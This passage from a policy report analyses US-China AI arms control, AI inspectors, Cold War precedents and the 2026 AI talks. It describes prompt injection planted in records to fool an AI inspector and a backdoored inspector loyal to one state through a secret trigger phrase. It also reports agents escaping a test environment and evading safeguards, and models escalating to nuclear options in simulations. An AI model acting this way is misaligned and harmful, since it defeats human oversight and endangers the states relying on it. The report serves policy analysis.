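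The arms control figures probably overstate the models' hostility, because the models could only choose between cooperating and refusing. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let them reject both options. The models did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time proposed cooperating on conditions, as a human negotiator might. An earlier crisis simulation by Payne, which Jensen and colleagues describe, is less encouraging. Models that led opposing states sometimes reduced the violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew.

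Developers have since released more capable models, which may advise differently. They won't necessarily be more cooperative, because *GT-HarmBench* showed no clear link between a model's general ability and its score.

### An inspector that reads secrets

An AI inspector could ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman identified. It would read a state's secret records and report only whether the state had kept its promise.

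Nuclear scientists have long worked on equipment for the same purpose. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a device that compares a warhead with one known to be genuine. Inspectors see only the counts they need to accept or reject the warhead being tested.

Cryptographers can do something similar with data. A zero-knowledge proof lets one side show that a claim is true without revealing anything more about the data behind it, as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains. These proofs work best for exactly defined calculations, but deciding whether a developer has trained a model to help make pathogens takes judgement.

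Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using an AI model for such questions. Applied to an agreement between states, their method would work like this:

1. The two states agree on a model, the exact question it will answer, and the only answers it may give, such as YES and NO.
2. They put the model in a sealed computer system and load the inspected state's records.
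3. The model reads the records and gives its answer to both states.
4. The system erases everything the model has read.

A single YES or NO answer carries at most one bit of information, however many records the model reads. But twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, so the states would have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a rival may also be able to infer how fast a laboratory is working by combining a series of compliance reports with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The rival could store the reports until it had better AI to analyse them. Daley fears a cycle in which a state shares less because it worries about spying, and its rival, now less sure that the state is complying, demands more access.

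The inspecting state worries instead that the AI's answer may be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether simple networks obeyed a colouring rule, and it was right only 35% of the time. Today's models are far more capable, but even a very good inspector could raise mostly false alarms. If it misjudges 1% of records and one record in 1,000 shows a real breach, only about 9% of its accusations will be true. The accused state might then have to reveal secrets to clear its name. One safer approach is to have the AI write a checking program that both sides can read before it runs. Gemini was better at writing such programs than at doing the check itself.

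A cheating state could try to fool an AI inspector, for example by hiding instructions to it in the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that AI inspection might be feasible in one to four years, but warned that models would first need to get better at resisting such tricks. Publishing the model would let both states examine it, but a cheating state could then privately test records on it until some fooled it. If the model is kept secret, at least one state has to trust it without being able to examine it.

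A state that builds an AI inspector could give it a hidden loyalty. A model can behave normally in tests and then act for that state when it receives a secret phrase. Shulman said in 2024 that buyers of another country's AI would have great difficulty confirming its loyalties. He compares the problem to Microsoft Windows, in which Russian and Chinese experts can look for back doors but can't be sure of finding them all.

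Both states must also trust the sealed system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes computing clusters whose security both sides can confirm. But Shumailov and colleagues note that a computer's timing or power use can reveal what it is processing. The AI chips they examined also had no built-in way to guarantee that they had erased the data.

Perhaps the inspector need not be neutral. *Who Watches?*, an Uppsala University study of arms control, found that the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 bilateral arrangements. State B could likewise build its own AI inspector and run it in a sealed system in A's building. B would already trust the AI, and A would mainly have to trust the seal, because a model that can output only YES or NO can't reveal much, even if it is loyal to B. It could still falsely report a violation. B might also fear that A would copy the model,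 so it would probably send an older one that was easier to fool.

This arrangement makes some use of each state's trust in its own AI, but the states would still disagree about doubtful cases. As Daley points out, no cryptographic method can determine who should settle them.

### Mundie's referee

Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, would give that decision to AI as well. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, set out Mundie's proposal in September 2025. It has three principles:

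1. Only AI can regulate AI, because human institutions are too slow.
2. Every AI system that the United States and China build should contain a "trust adjudicator", an independent layer that checks each action before the system carries it out. It would check actions that people ordered as well as those the AI chose for itself.
3. The two countries should negotiate the details as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated nuclear arms control. One working group would handle the technology, another the law, and a third the diplomacy.

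The adjudicator would first apply national law. Both countries already ban murder, theft and fraud, and neither would have to adopt the other's laws. Where no written law applied, the adjudicator would use what Mundie calls doxa, widely shared beliefs about matters such as honesty, fairness and respect for human life. It would use the law against theft to stop an AI agent told to empty a stranger's bank account, and it might use the shared belief in honesty to stop one told to deceive a lonely customer in a way that broke no law.

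Mundie and colleagues have tried to teach a language model basic moral reasoning with 200 fables from two countries. He called the experiment small but promising. Friedman reports no measurements and concedes that the whole plan may be impossible.

The plan gives companies a reason to take part. Friedman would not accept a Chinese artificial hip containing AI unless both countries had built in common ethical rules. Under the plan, the two powers would trade AI products only with countries that followed the rules, so a company that left out the adjudicator could lose its largest foreign markets.

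*GT-HarmBench* offers some support for using a trusted third party. Without help, six models reached the socially better outcome 62% of the time. That rate rose by 31 percentage points when the instructions described a trusted mediator giving each side a private recommendation, a larger gain than messages, contracts, penalties or payments produced. But the instructions stated that the mediator was trustworthy, whereas rival governments would have to establish that for themselves.

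They have no agreed test for doing so. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments in which five AI models made decisions for imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. An AI referee would also make so many decisions that rare errors would matter. If it judged a billion actions a day and was wrong about one in a million, it would make 1,000 mistakes a day.

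Friedman wants AI to follow the laws of the country where people use it, which would cause other problems. An American AI writing assistant used in China might have to block criticism of the Communist Party that it would allow in the United States. He also gives no rule for actions that cross a border. If a Chinese agency told an AI to break into an American network, the order might be legal in China and a crime in the United States.

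Weapons are the hardest case. A referee designed to protect human life would block much of what weapons are built to do. A state that led in military AI would have little reason to install one, especially if its rival had helped design the part that could stop its weapons from firing. Each state would want a referee on its rival's drones but not on its own, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a promise to install referees, because an army could load different software after the inspectors left.

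The proposal suits civilian products better, particularly if the referee enforces a short list of acts that both countries already treat as serious crimes. It could stop many criminals who use AI through a company's app or website, but not those who download a model's weights and remove the referee.

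## What earlier agreements between rivals show

The United States and the Soviet Union made several narrow agreements during their arms race, although they had no neutral referee and by the mid-1980s owned more than 60,000 nuclear weapons between them. The United States and China made a narrow agreement on hacking in 2015. Some of these agreements worked, and one failed badly.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. Both wanted to avoid a nuclear war started by accident or miscalculation, as the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) explains.

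The 1963 hotline agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to keep the link running on their own territory and deliver messages promptly to their leaders. According to the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the link consisted of teletype machines joined by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. It needed no inspectors, because operators exchanged regular test messages and would soon notice if the line failed. A state that cut the link would gain little and could no longer use it to explain its moves in a crisis.

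The link proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an attack.

Leaders can also lie over a hotline. In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although they had just killed that government's leader. A rival may also refuse to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

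### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that West Germany and as many as seven other countries could soon build nuclear weapons. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) explains why this alarmed both superpowers. Countries with their own bombs could resist pressure from Washington or Moscow, and a regional war could draw the superpowers into a nuclear war. Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb.

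The treaty they negotiated, which opened for signature in 1968, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to acquire any. In return, *The Nuclear Club* recounts, all countries kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five were to work towards disarmament. Cameron notes that the treaty did not set any specific cuts.

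Both superpowers gave something up to get the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States quietly dropped a plan for a nuclear-armed NATO fleet with crews from several countries. The Soviet Union stopped asking for an explicit ban on training American allies to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. Neither had to slow its own nuclear programme, and the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s.

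Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection system, countries declare their nuclear material and international inspectors measure it. National intelligence agencies give the inspectors tips about secret sites. Baker found that Iraq nearly built a bomb despite the inspections, which led governments to strengthen them greatly.

Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, four went on to build nuclear weapons: China, India, Israel and South Africa, which later gave them up. The treaty may not be the only reason the other four did not, since Australia, Japan and West Germany also had American protection. But in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the superpowers colluded to coerce countries that held out, and that this was practical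 only because most countries complied willingly. In a review for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing nuclear strength.

The two rivals even shared intelligence. In August 1977 the Soviet Union discovered, probably with the help of a spy, that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, which checked the claim with its satellites and joined its allies in pressing South Africa to stop. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article by William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, credits this effort with halting the test, although South Africa still built six bombs.

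In 1977 Washington could check Moscow's warning by photographing the site itself. A warning about a terrorist's use of AI would also need evidence that the other side could check.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Early in his presidency, Kennedy worried about the American nuclear weapons held in Europe for NATO allies. Officials feared that an ally might seize one or that someone mentally disturbed might try to fire one. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans were under way to fit them with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without a code.

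An unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, so Washington had reason to want Soviet weapons to have locks like those on American ones. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech, so Soviet officials could learn of the idea without receiving the design. No formal agreement followed, and neither side could inspect the other's locks.

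Sharing the idea of a lock was safer than sharing the hardware, because a lock's full design might reveal how a warhead works or help someone defeat the lock. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration reportedly refused a Chinese request for lock technology because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.

Better locks may also encourage a government to take other risks. Once Kennedy's locks were on the way, the United States resumed deployments, and it had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe by the late 1960s. Military planners had other reasons for that build-up, but it fits Stafford and colleagues' finding that a safer technology can be more tempting to use.

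Like a nuclear lock, a check on who may use a biology model keeps a dangerous tool from unauthorised people and does not make the tool more powerful. American developers could explain to their Chinese counterparts how such a check works without handing over its code.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. American planners saw little military use for germs, which act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Both superpowers also had reason to keep a cheap means of mass killing from weaker countries. The convention the two superpowers signed in 1972 bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons.

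The agreement did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the breach in 1992.

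The Soviet Union could hide the work because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. It may have acted partly out of fear. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too. The convention had no inspections, so it did nothing to correct that belief or to stop a country from seeking an advantage.

In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but it stayed in the convention and did not resume making biological weapons. It had already given up those weapons for its own reasons, so it lost very little by keeping the promise and had little to threaten the Soviet Union with. To comply, the Soviet Union would have had to end a programme it valued. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, partly to protect commercial and defence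 secrets.

The Soviet case is mainly a warning about what governments themselves will do. The Soviet government built germ weapons for its own forces and did not want private groups to have them. States could therefore keep a promise to deny terrorists AI-designed pathogens, even if they would break a promise not to design such pathogens in military laboratories.

### The Obama–Xi understanding

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Obama wanted to protect American companies, and Xi arrived for his visit under threat of sanctions. The agreement did not stop either side from spying on the other's government and armed forces, and both did so. American officials and private security companies watched for breaches.

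One of those companies, FireEye, studied 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) found that 182 hit American networks. FireEye's monthly count of break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% over two years and reported that China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

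But nearly half of the fall came before the understanding. FireEye attributed the change partly to Xi's reforms of the armed forces, which put hacking under tighter central control. Public reports had also exposed Chinese hackers, and in May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, thought the threat of sanctions helped as well.

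Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggested that American exposure of the hackers had helped Xi, who wanted to stop officials from using state resources for their own profit. If so, China cut back on hacking partly for its own reasons, and the understanding required less of China than it seemed to.

The figures may also overstate the fall. FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, and hackers who became more careful may have escaped notice. It still found 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the understanding. Some of the data they sought, such as navigation software, had both military and commercial uses, so even a confirmed theft did not prove that the understanding had been broken.

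The improvement did not last. In November 2018, a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China was breaking the pledge. The next month the Justice Department charged two hackers, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies. Beijing denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war and the United States had imposed tariffs on China, so Beijing had less to lose from another dispute.

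### Which features went with success

The locks never led to an agreement, so only four of the cases can be compared directly. The entries are rough judgements:

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Chance that the rival would notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Very small | High | Lasted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Small for the superpowers | Fairly high after reforms | Mostly held |
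| Biological Weapons Convention | Large in Soviet eyes | Low | Soviet breach of almost 20 years |
| Obama–Xi understanding | Large | Moderate | Held for a time, at least in part |

Agreements with fewer parties do not always last longer. The understanding on hacking had two parties and weakened within about three years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties and has lasted for decades, partly because two powerful countries wanted it and could put pressure on the rest.

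Wanting to avoid the same harm was not enough either. The Soviet Union did not want to be attacked with germ weapons but still wanted its own. Agreements worked better when neither side wanted what they were meant to prevent. For example, neither superpower wanted an accidental war or a South African nuclear bomb.

By this test too, an agreement on biological misuse looks stronger than one on hacking. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expects both countries to keep their ability to hack. But four cases can't show how much each feature matters, particularly since the two agreements where a country could gain the most by cheating were also hard to check.

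### Can small steps build trust?

Kydd argues that a state can start sending costly signals of its good motives with small steps that carry limited risk.

The earlier payoff tables show how large a first step should be. Suppose two states are considering a major agreement. Each may be well-meaning, with stag hunt payoffs, or a cheat, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each thinks the other is only 10% likely to be well-meaning, so neither will risk the major agreement. They first try a smaller agreement with the same payoffs scaled down, and go on to the major one only if both keep the smaller one.

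A state that intends to cheat can break the small agreement, which reveals its intentions, or keep it in order to break the major one later. It breaks the small agreement only if the stakes are more than 20% of those in the major one. A well-meaning state fears being cheated in the small agreement, so it takes part only if the stakes are below 25% of those in the major one. The small agreement therefore reveals the states' intentions only if its stakes are between 20% and 25% of those in the major agreement.

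More generally, if *t* is each state's estimate of the probability that the other is well-meaning, and *t* is below one half, the range runs from 2*t* to 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). At *t* = 20%, it is 40% to 67%. At 5%, it is 10% to 11%, so two governments that judged the stakes slightly differently would probably miss it. In his 2005 book, Kydd concluded that well-meaning states can in principle always find a step of the right size. The example is consistent with this, but it also shows that the step is hard to find when trust is very low.

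Agreeing to a hotline reveals little about a state's motives, because a state planning an attack would also agree to one. A promise to keep AI from terrorists also reveals little if both governments would have done so anyway.

The public may distrust even a large concession from a rival. *Quick on the Draw*, a 2022 survey experiment on Americans by Seok Joon Kim, found that people took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a sign of hostility but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as a sign of goodwill. An American president who wanted to respond to a Chinese concession might have trouble persuading voters that it was sincere.

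Small agreements can also give cover for racing. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. McNamara told the Senate that the ban could increase American superiority because the United States was better at underground testing. According to Cameron, McNamara privately told the West German chancellor that both countries should keep expanding their forces. Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators had counted weapons while ignoring the race to make them faster and more accurate.

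But the new weapons were partly concessions made to secure the agreements. Cameron argues that they won over sceptics at home and reassured allies, who then had less reason to build bombs of their own. An AI agreement could need similar concessions. A president might, for example, promise the Senate more money for military AI in return for its support. How good a deal that was would depend on whether the two powers could otherwise have agreed to slow the race. If they could have, it would be a bad one.

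A state can also show its intentions through choices at home, which leave it less exposed to cheating. In the late 1980s Gorbachev released dissidents and let more Soviet Jews emigrate, and Western governments began to trust him more. A government that held back its companies' most profitable models for safety reasons might give its rival similar evidence.

### Do narrow agreements widen?

When the hotline agreement was signed, Kennedy (1963) hoped in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* that broader measures would follow. The test ban came within two months, but the hotline did not necessarily cause it, because both agreements followed the Cuban crisis, which had convinced the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that confrontation was not working.

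The two governments upgraded the link in 1971 and agreed in 1984 to add fax machines, which could send maps and charts, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). These changes made the agreement work better but kept it narrow.

Cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons grew. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, the superpowers helped create a group of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports. They also spent two years drafting a ban on radiological weapons, which never became a treaty. War on the Rocks credits personal relationships for part of this cooperation. The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev and his American counterpart, George Bunn, agreed on the scope of inspections during a hike near Geneva.

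Those habits did not survive every change in politics. Potter and Bidgood wrote in 2018 that disputes between Washington and Moscow had begun to damage even this cooperation. Petrovics warns in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) that a three-way arms race with China would erode it further. The understanding on hacking did not lead to a broader one.

Negotiators who already work together can move faster when leaders want a broader agreement. But the Cold War record gives little reason to think that a narrow agreement will make leaders want one. The United States and China should therefore choose a first AI agreement that would be worth having even if nothing followed, as the hotline was. (For their 2024 statement on nuclear launch, see "What the United States and China have agreed on AI".)

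### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, sees some merit in comparing AI to nuclear weapons, but his *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) also describes several differences, including who builds the technology. The superpowers' governments controlled their own bombs, whereas in the United States competing private companies build the strongest AI. A president who makes a promise to China must therefore get those companies to keep it.

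The Non-Proliferation Treaty had to cover private companies too, because some run nuclear power stations. Nuclear inspectors can rely on a fairly clear line between producing electricity and making a bomb. Sullivan points out that AI has no such line, since the same model can help with scientific research and with killing people.

Model weights are also much easier to copy than a bomb. International inspectors treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, and a theft leaves the inventory short, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. At one byte per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model would fit on a 2-terabyte portable drive.

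AI chips are more like plutonium, because they are physical, scarce and hard to make. A group that stole a large model would still need many chips to run it at scale. Controls on chips could slow misuse for a while, but smaller models keep getting better, and a criminal may need only one good answer. Werbach suggests joint research on whether digital fingerprints could show which open model an attacker had used. A fingerprint would help investigators after an attack, unless the attacker had removed it.

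The main difference from nuclear weapons is that an AI might act against its owner. A nuclear lock only has to stop people, because a warhead has no aims, but a safeguard on an AI system may also have to stop the system itself. The system can search for a way round the safeguard, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their test environment in July 2026. A hotline would also be less reassuring. In 1967 Johnson knew where his aircraft were going and why, but a president whose AI had broken into a Chinese network might not know what it was trying to do or whether it had stopped.

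This danger could give the two powers a stronger common interest than nuclear weapons did, since neither wants an AI that no government controls. But Sullivan notes that experts disagree about how powerful AI will become and how soon. Governments may disagree too, and one that trusts its own AI may see loss of control as mainly its rival's problem.

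## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

By 5 December 2026 the United States and China had held at least two formal rounds of talks on AI. They had also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. For several other commitments, the only public account comes from American officials:

| Commitment | Who has announced it | What exists, as far as the public can tell |
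|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Both governments | A statement, with no means of checking it |
| A dialogue on AI (May 2026) | Both governments | A first round in September 2026 |
| A protocol on non-state actors (May 2026) | United States | A plan |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments | An agreement to create it, with no reported use |
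| Humans involved in major military decisions (November 2026) | United States | Remarks by Bessent |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | United States | Remarks by Trump |

### From Geneva to Busan

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second round.

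In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

The nuclear promise covers only the final decision. An AI system could still watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm was genuine and recommend a strike, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might simply follow its advice. Neither government can inspect the other's command systems to see how much they rely on AI. But both have little reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the promise is easy to keep. Its main value may be reassurance, since a state that believed its rival had automated its launch decision might be tempted to do the same.

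Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but it did not restart the AI talks. Officials later began planning an AI dialogue for September 2026, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first under the Trump administration. The truce became important to AI because the two governments placed this dialogue inside their trade negotiations.

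### The protocol on non-state actors

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public for fear of what hackers would do with it. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. He did not mention a protocol in the remarks TAG24 reported.

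Four months later, after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September, Bessent said he still hoped to start discussing protocols on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. The Straits Times reported that in his speech of 10 November he spoke of exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Those exchanges could help prevent misuse but would not oblige anyone to keep models from criminals.

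A protocol would also need a narrower aim than the one Bessent described, because almost everyone who uses AI is a non-state actor, including universities, hospitals and the American companies that build the models. The governments would have to specify which models the protocol covered, which users it should keep out, and whether developers could publish a model's weights. The last question would be harder for China (see "How the race can undermine a narrow agreement"). Neither government appears to have published a draft.

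### Washington, September 2026

China's commerce ministry counts the September talks between Bessent and He as the two countries' first AI dialogue. They took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, at the end of his visit, the White House promised in a fact sheet a continuing dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", with a meeting by November, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry announced the same two measures.

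The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because if an escaped AI agent broke into a military network, the officers who noticed it might not work with the officials who received AI warnings.

The two accounts differed on what to call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The name itself is unimportant, but if the White House could describe a polite reply as an agreement, its account of more important promises also needs confirmation from Beijing.

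Holding the dialogue inside the trade talks helps because Bessent and He meet regularly and answer directly to their presidents, unlike the officials in Geneva. However, a dispute over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the AI safety talks. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested that the governments discuss chip exports at separate meetings to create a better atmosphere. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), so the AI dialogue may soon face such a dispute.

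### How an incident channel would work

Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose that an American company's agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and head for a Chinese AI platform instead of Hugging Face. A useful warning would involve four steps:

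1. The company notices the escape and judges that it is serious enough to report.
2. The company tells the American government, and an official with the authority to do so alerts Beijing.
3. The message describes when the agents escaped, which networks they have reached, how to recognise them and whether the company has stopped them.
4. Chinese officials acknowledge the message, help the platform to block the agents, and avoid treating the intrusion as an attack while they check the story.

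The governments have not publicly defined any of these steps. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. In November, EconoTimes found that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials may have settled some of this in private.

Choosing what should trigger a warning is difficult. If the governments set the threshold low, each will receive many warnings about minor incidents and learn a good deal about the other's AI from them. If they set it high, an incident may spread while officials argue about whether it is serious. A rule based on where AI agents have gone would be quicker to apply than one based on how dangerous they are. For example, a company could have to report any agent that had entered a network in the other country without permission.

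The American government depends on private companies to report an escape, so it may not learn of one in time to warn Beijing. OpenAI's newer monitoring would have caught the July escape more than a day before the break-in, which would be enough time for a warning if the company and the government both acted on it. Without such monitoring, the victim might discover the intrusion first. The channel should therefore let governments ask questions as well as give warnings, so that Beijing could describe an intrusion and ask whether an American system was responsible.

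How much a warning reassures its recipient depends on whether the sender might be lying. In an illustrative case, Beijing detects an intrusion by an American AI and at first thinks there is a 40% chance that it is an accident and a 60% chance that it is an attack. It expects Washington to send a warning after 90% of real accidents. The table shows how Beijing's estimate changes with its view of how often Washington would send a false warning to disguise an attack:

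| Attacks that come with a false warning | Chance of an accident, if a warning arrives | Chance of an accident, if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 7% |
| 30% | 67% | 9% |
| 90% | 40% | 40% |

A warning sent through the channel makes an accident much more likely to be the explanation if Washington would rarely disguise an attack as an accident, but Beijing learns nothing from it if Washington would disguise nearly every attack that way. Hard-to-forge records, such as a log of the agents' instructions, could move the two governments from the bottom of the table towards the top.

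But a trusted channel also makes silence more alarming. In the top row, if Washington fails to send a warning after an accident, Beijing's estimate of the chance that it was an accident falls from 40% to 7%. The channel would help in the nine out of ten accidents when a warning is sent, but would make the other one more dangerous. To keep such failures rare, each government would need staff on duty at all hours, companies that report quickly, and regular tests of the line, like those that kept the Cold War hotline working.

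A warning about criminals would require a different response. If an American company caught a group in China trying to design a pathogen, Chinese police would have to find the group, and Chinese developers would have to refuse it service. Bessent has named non-state actors as a subject for the dialogue, but it is not clear that the incident channel would carry warnings about them.

### What came out of Shenzhen

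Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account did not mention the incident channel, guardrails or military AI.

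Trump went further the next day, telling reporters in Washington that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not explain what the guardrails would require or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

This was a change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win the race. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that even in Shenzhen he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation. He may see no contradiction in rejecting rules from an international body while accepting a deal between two countries. Beijing prefers to work through the United Nations, which Guo said in September should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing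 to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Washington may therefore want joint guardrails instead of global rules, while Beijing may want them as a step towards global rules.

Bessent announced another agreement on 20 November. He told CNBC that the two presidents wanted humans "always" to be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes.

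If Beijing confirms it, this promise would require more than the nuclear one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can make decisions faster than their opponents. Requiring a human to approve each decision slows this down. Liao supports the understanding, but he thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the governments define which decisions humans must make.

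Bessent described the promise in two ways that could lead to very different rules. He said at one point that humans should be involved in any military decision made by AI, and at another that no major military operation should start without a human. An officer who launched a swarm of drones that then chose their own targets would satisfy the second rule but perhaps break the first. Even the first, stricter rule might achieve little in a fast battle. If an AI system proposed 200 targets an hour, an officer who reviewed every one would have 18 seconds for each.

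Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be very hard to check because a weapon that waits for a human's approval can look identical to one that does not.

The two governments planned the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. No outcome appears to be public. Trump and Xi are due to meet again on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit in Miami.

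### Neither side has offered to slow down

Trump ruled out slowing down on the same day that the two governments announced the incident channel. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and accused China of wanting to stop American progress. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more and that he did not want to share what lay behind its lead, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

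A large lead could also be a reason to accept a pause, because in Gan's model it gives the leader more time to respond if the other side cheats. If Trump is right about the size of the lead, the United States could pause more safely now than after China had caught up. But China would be less willing to agree now, because the pause would keep it a year behind.

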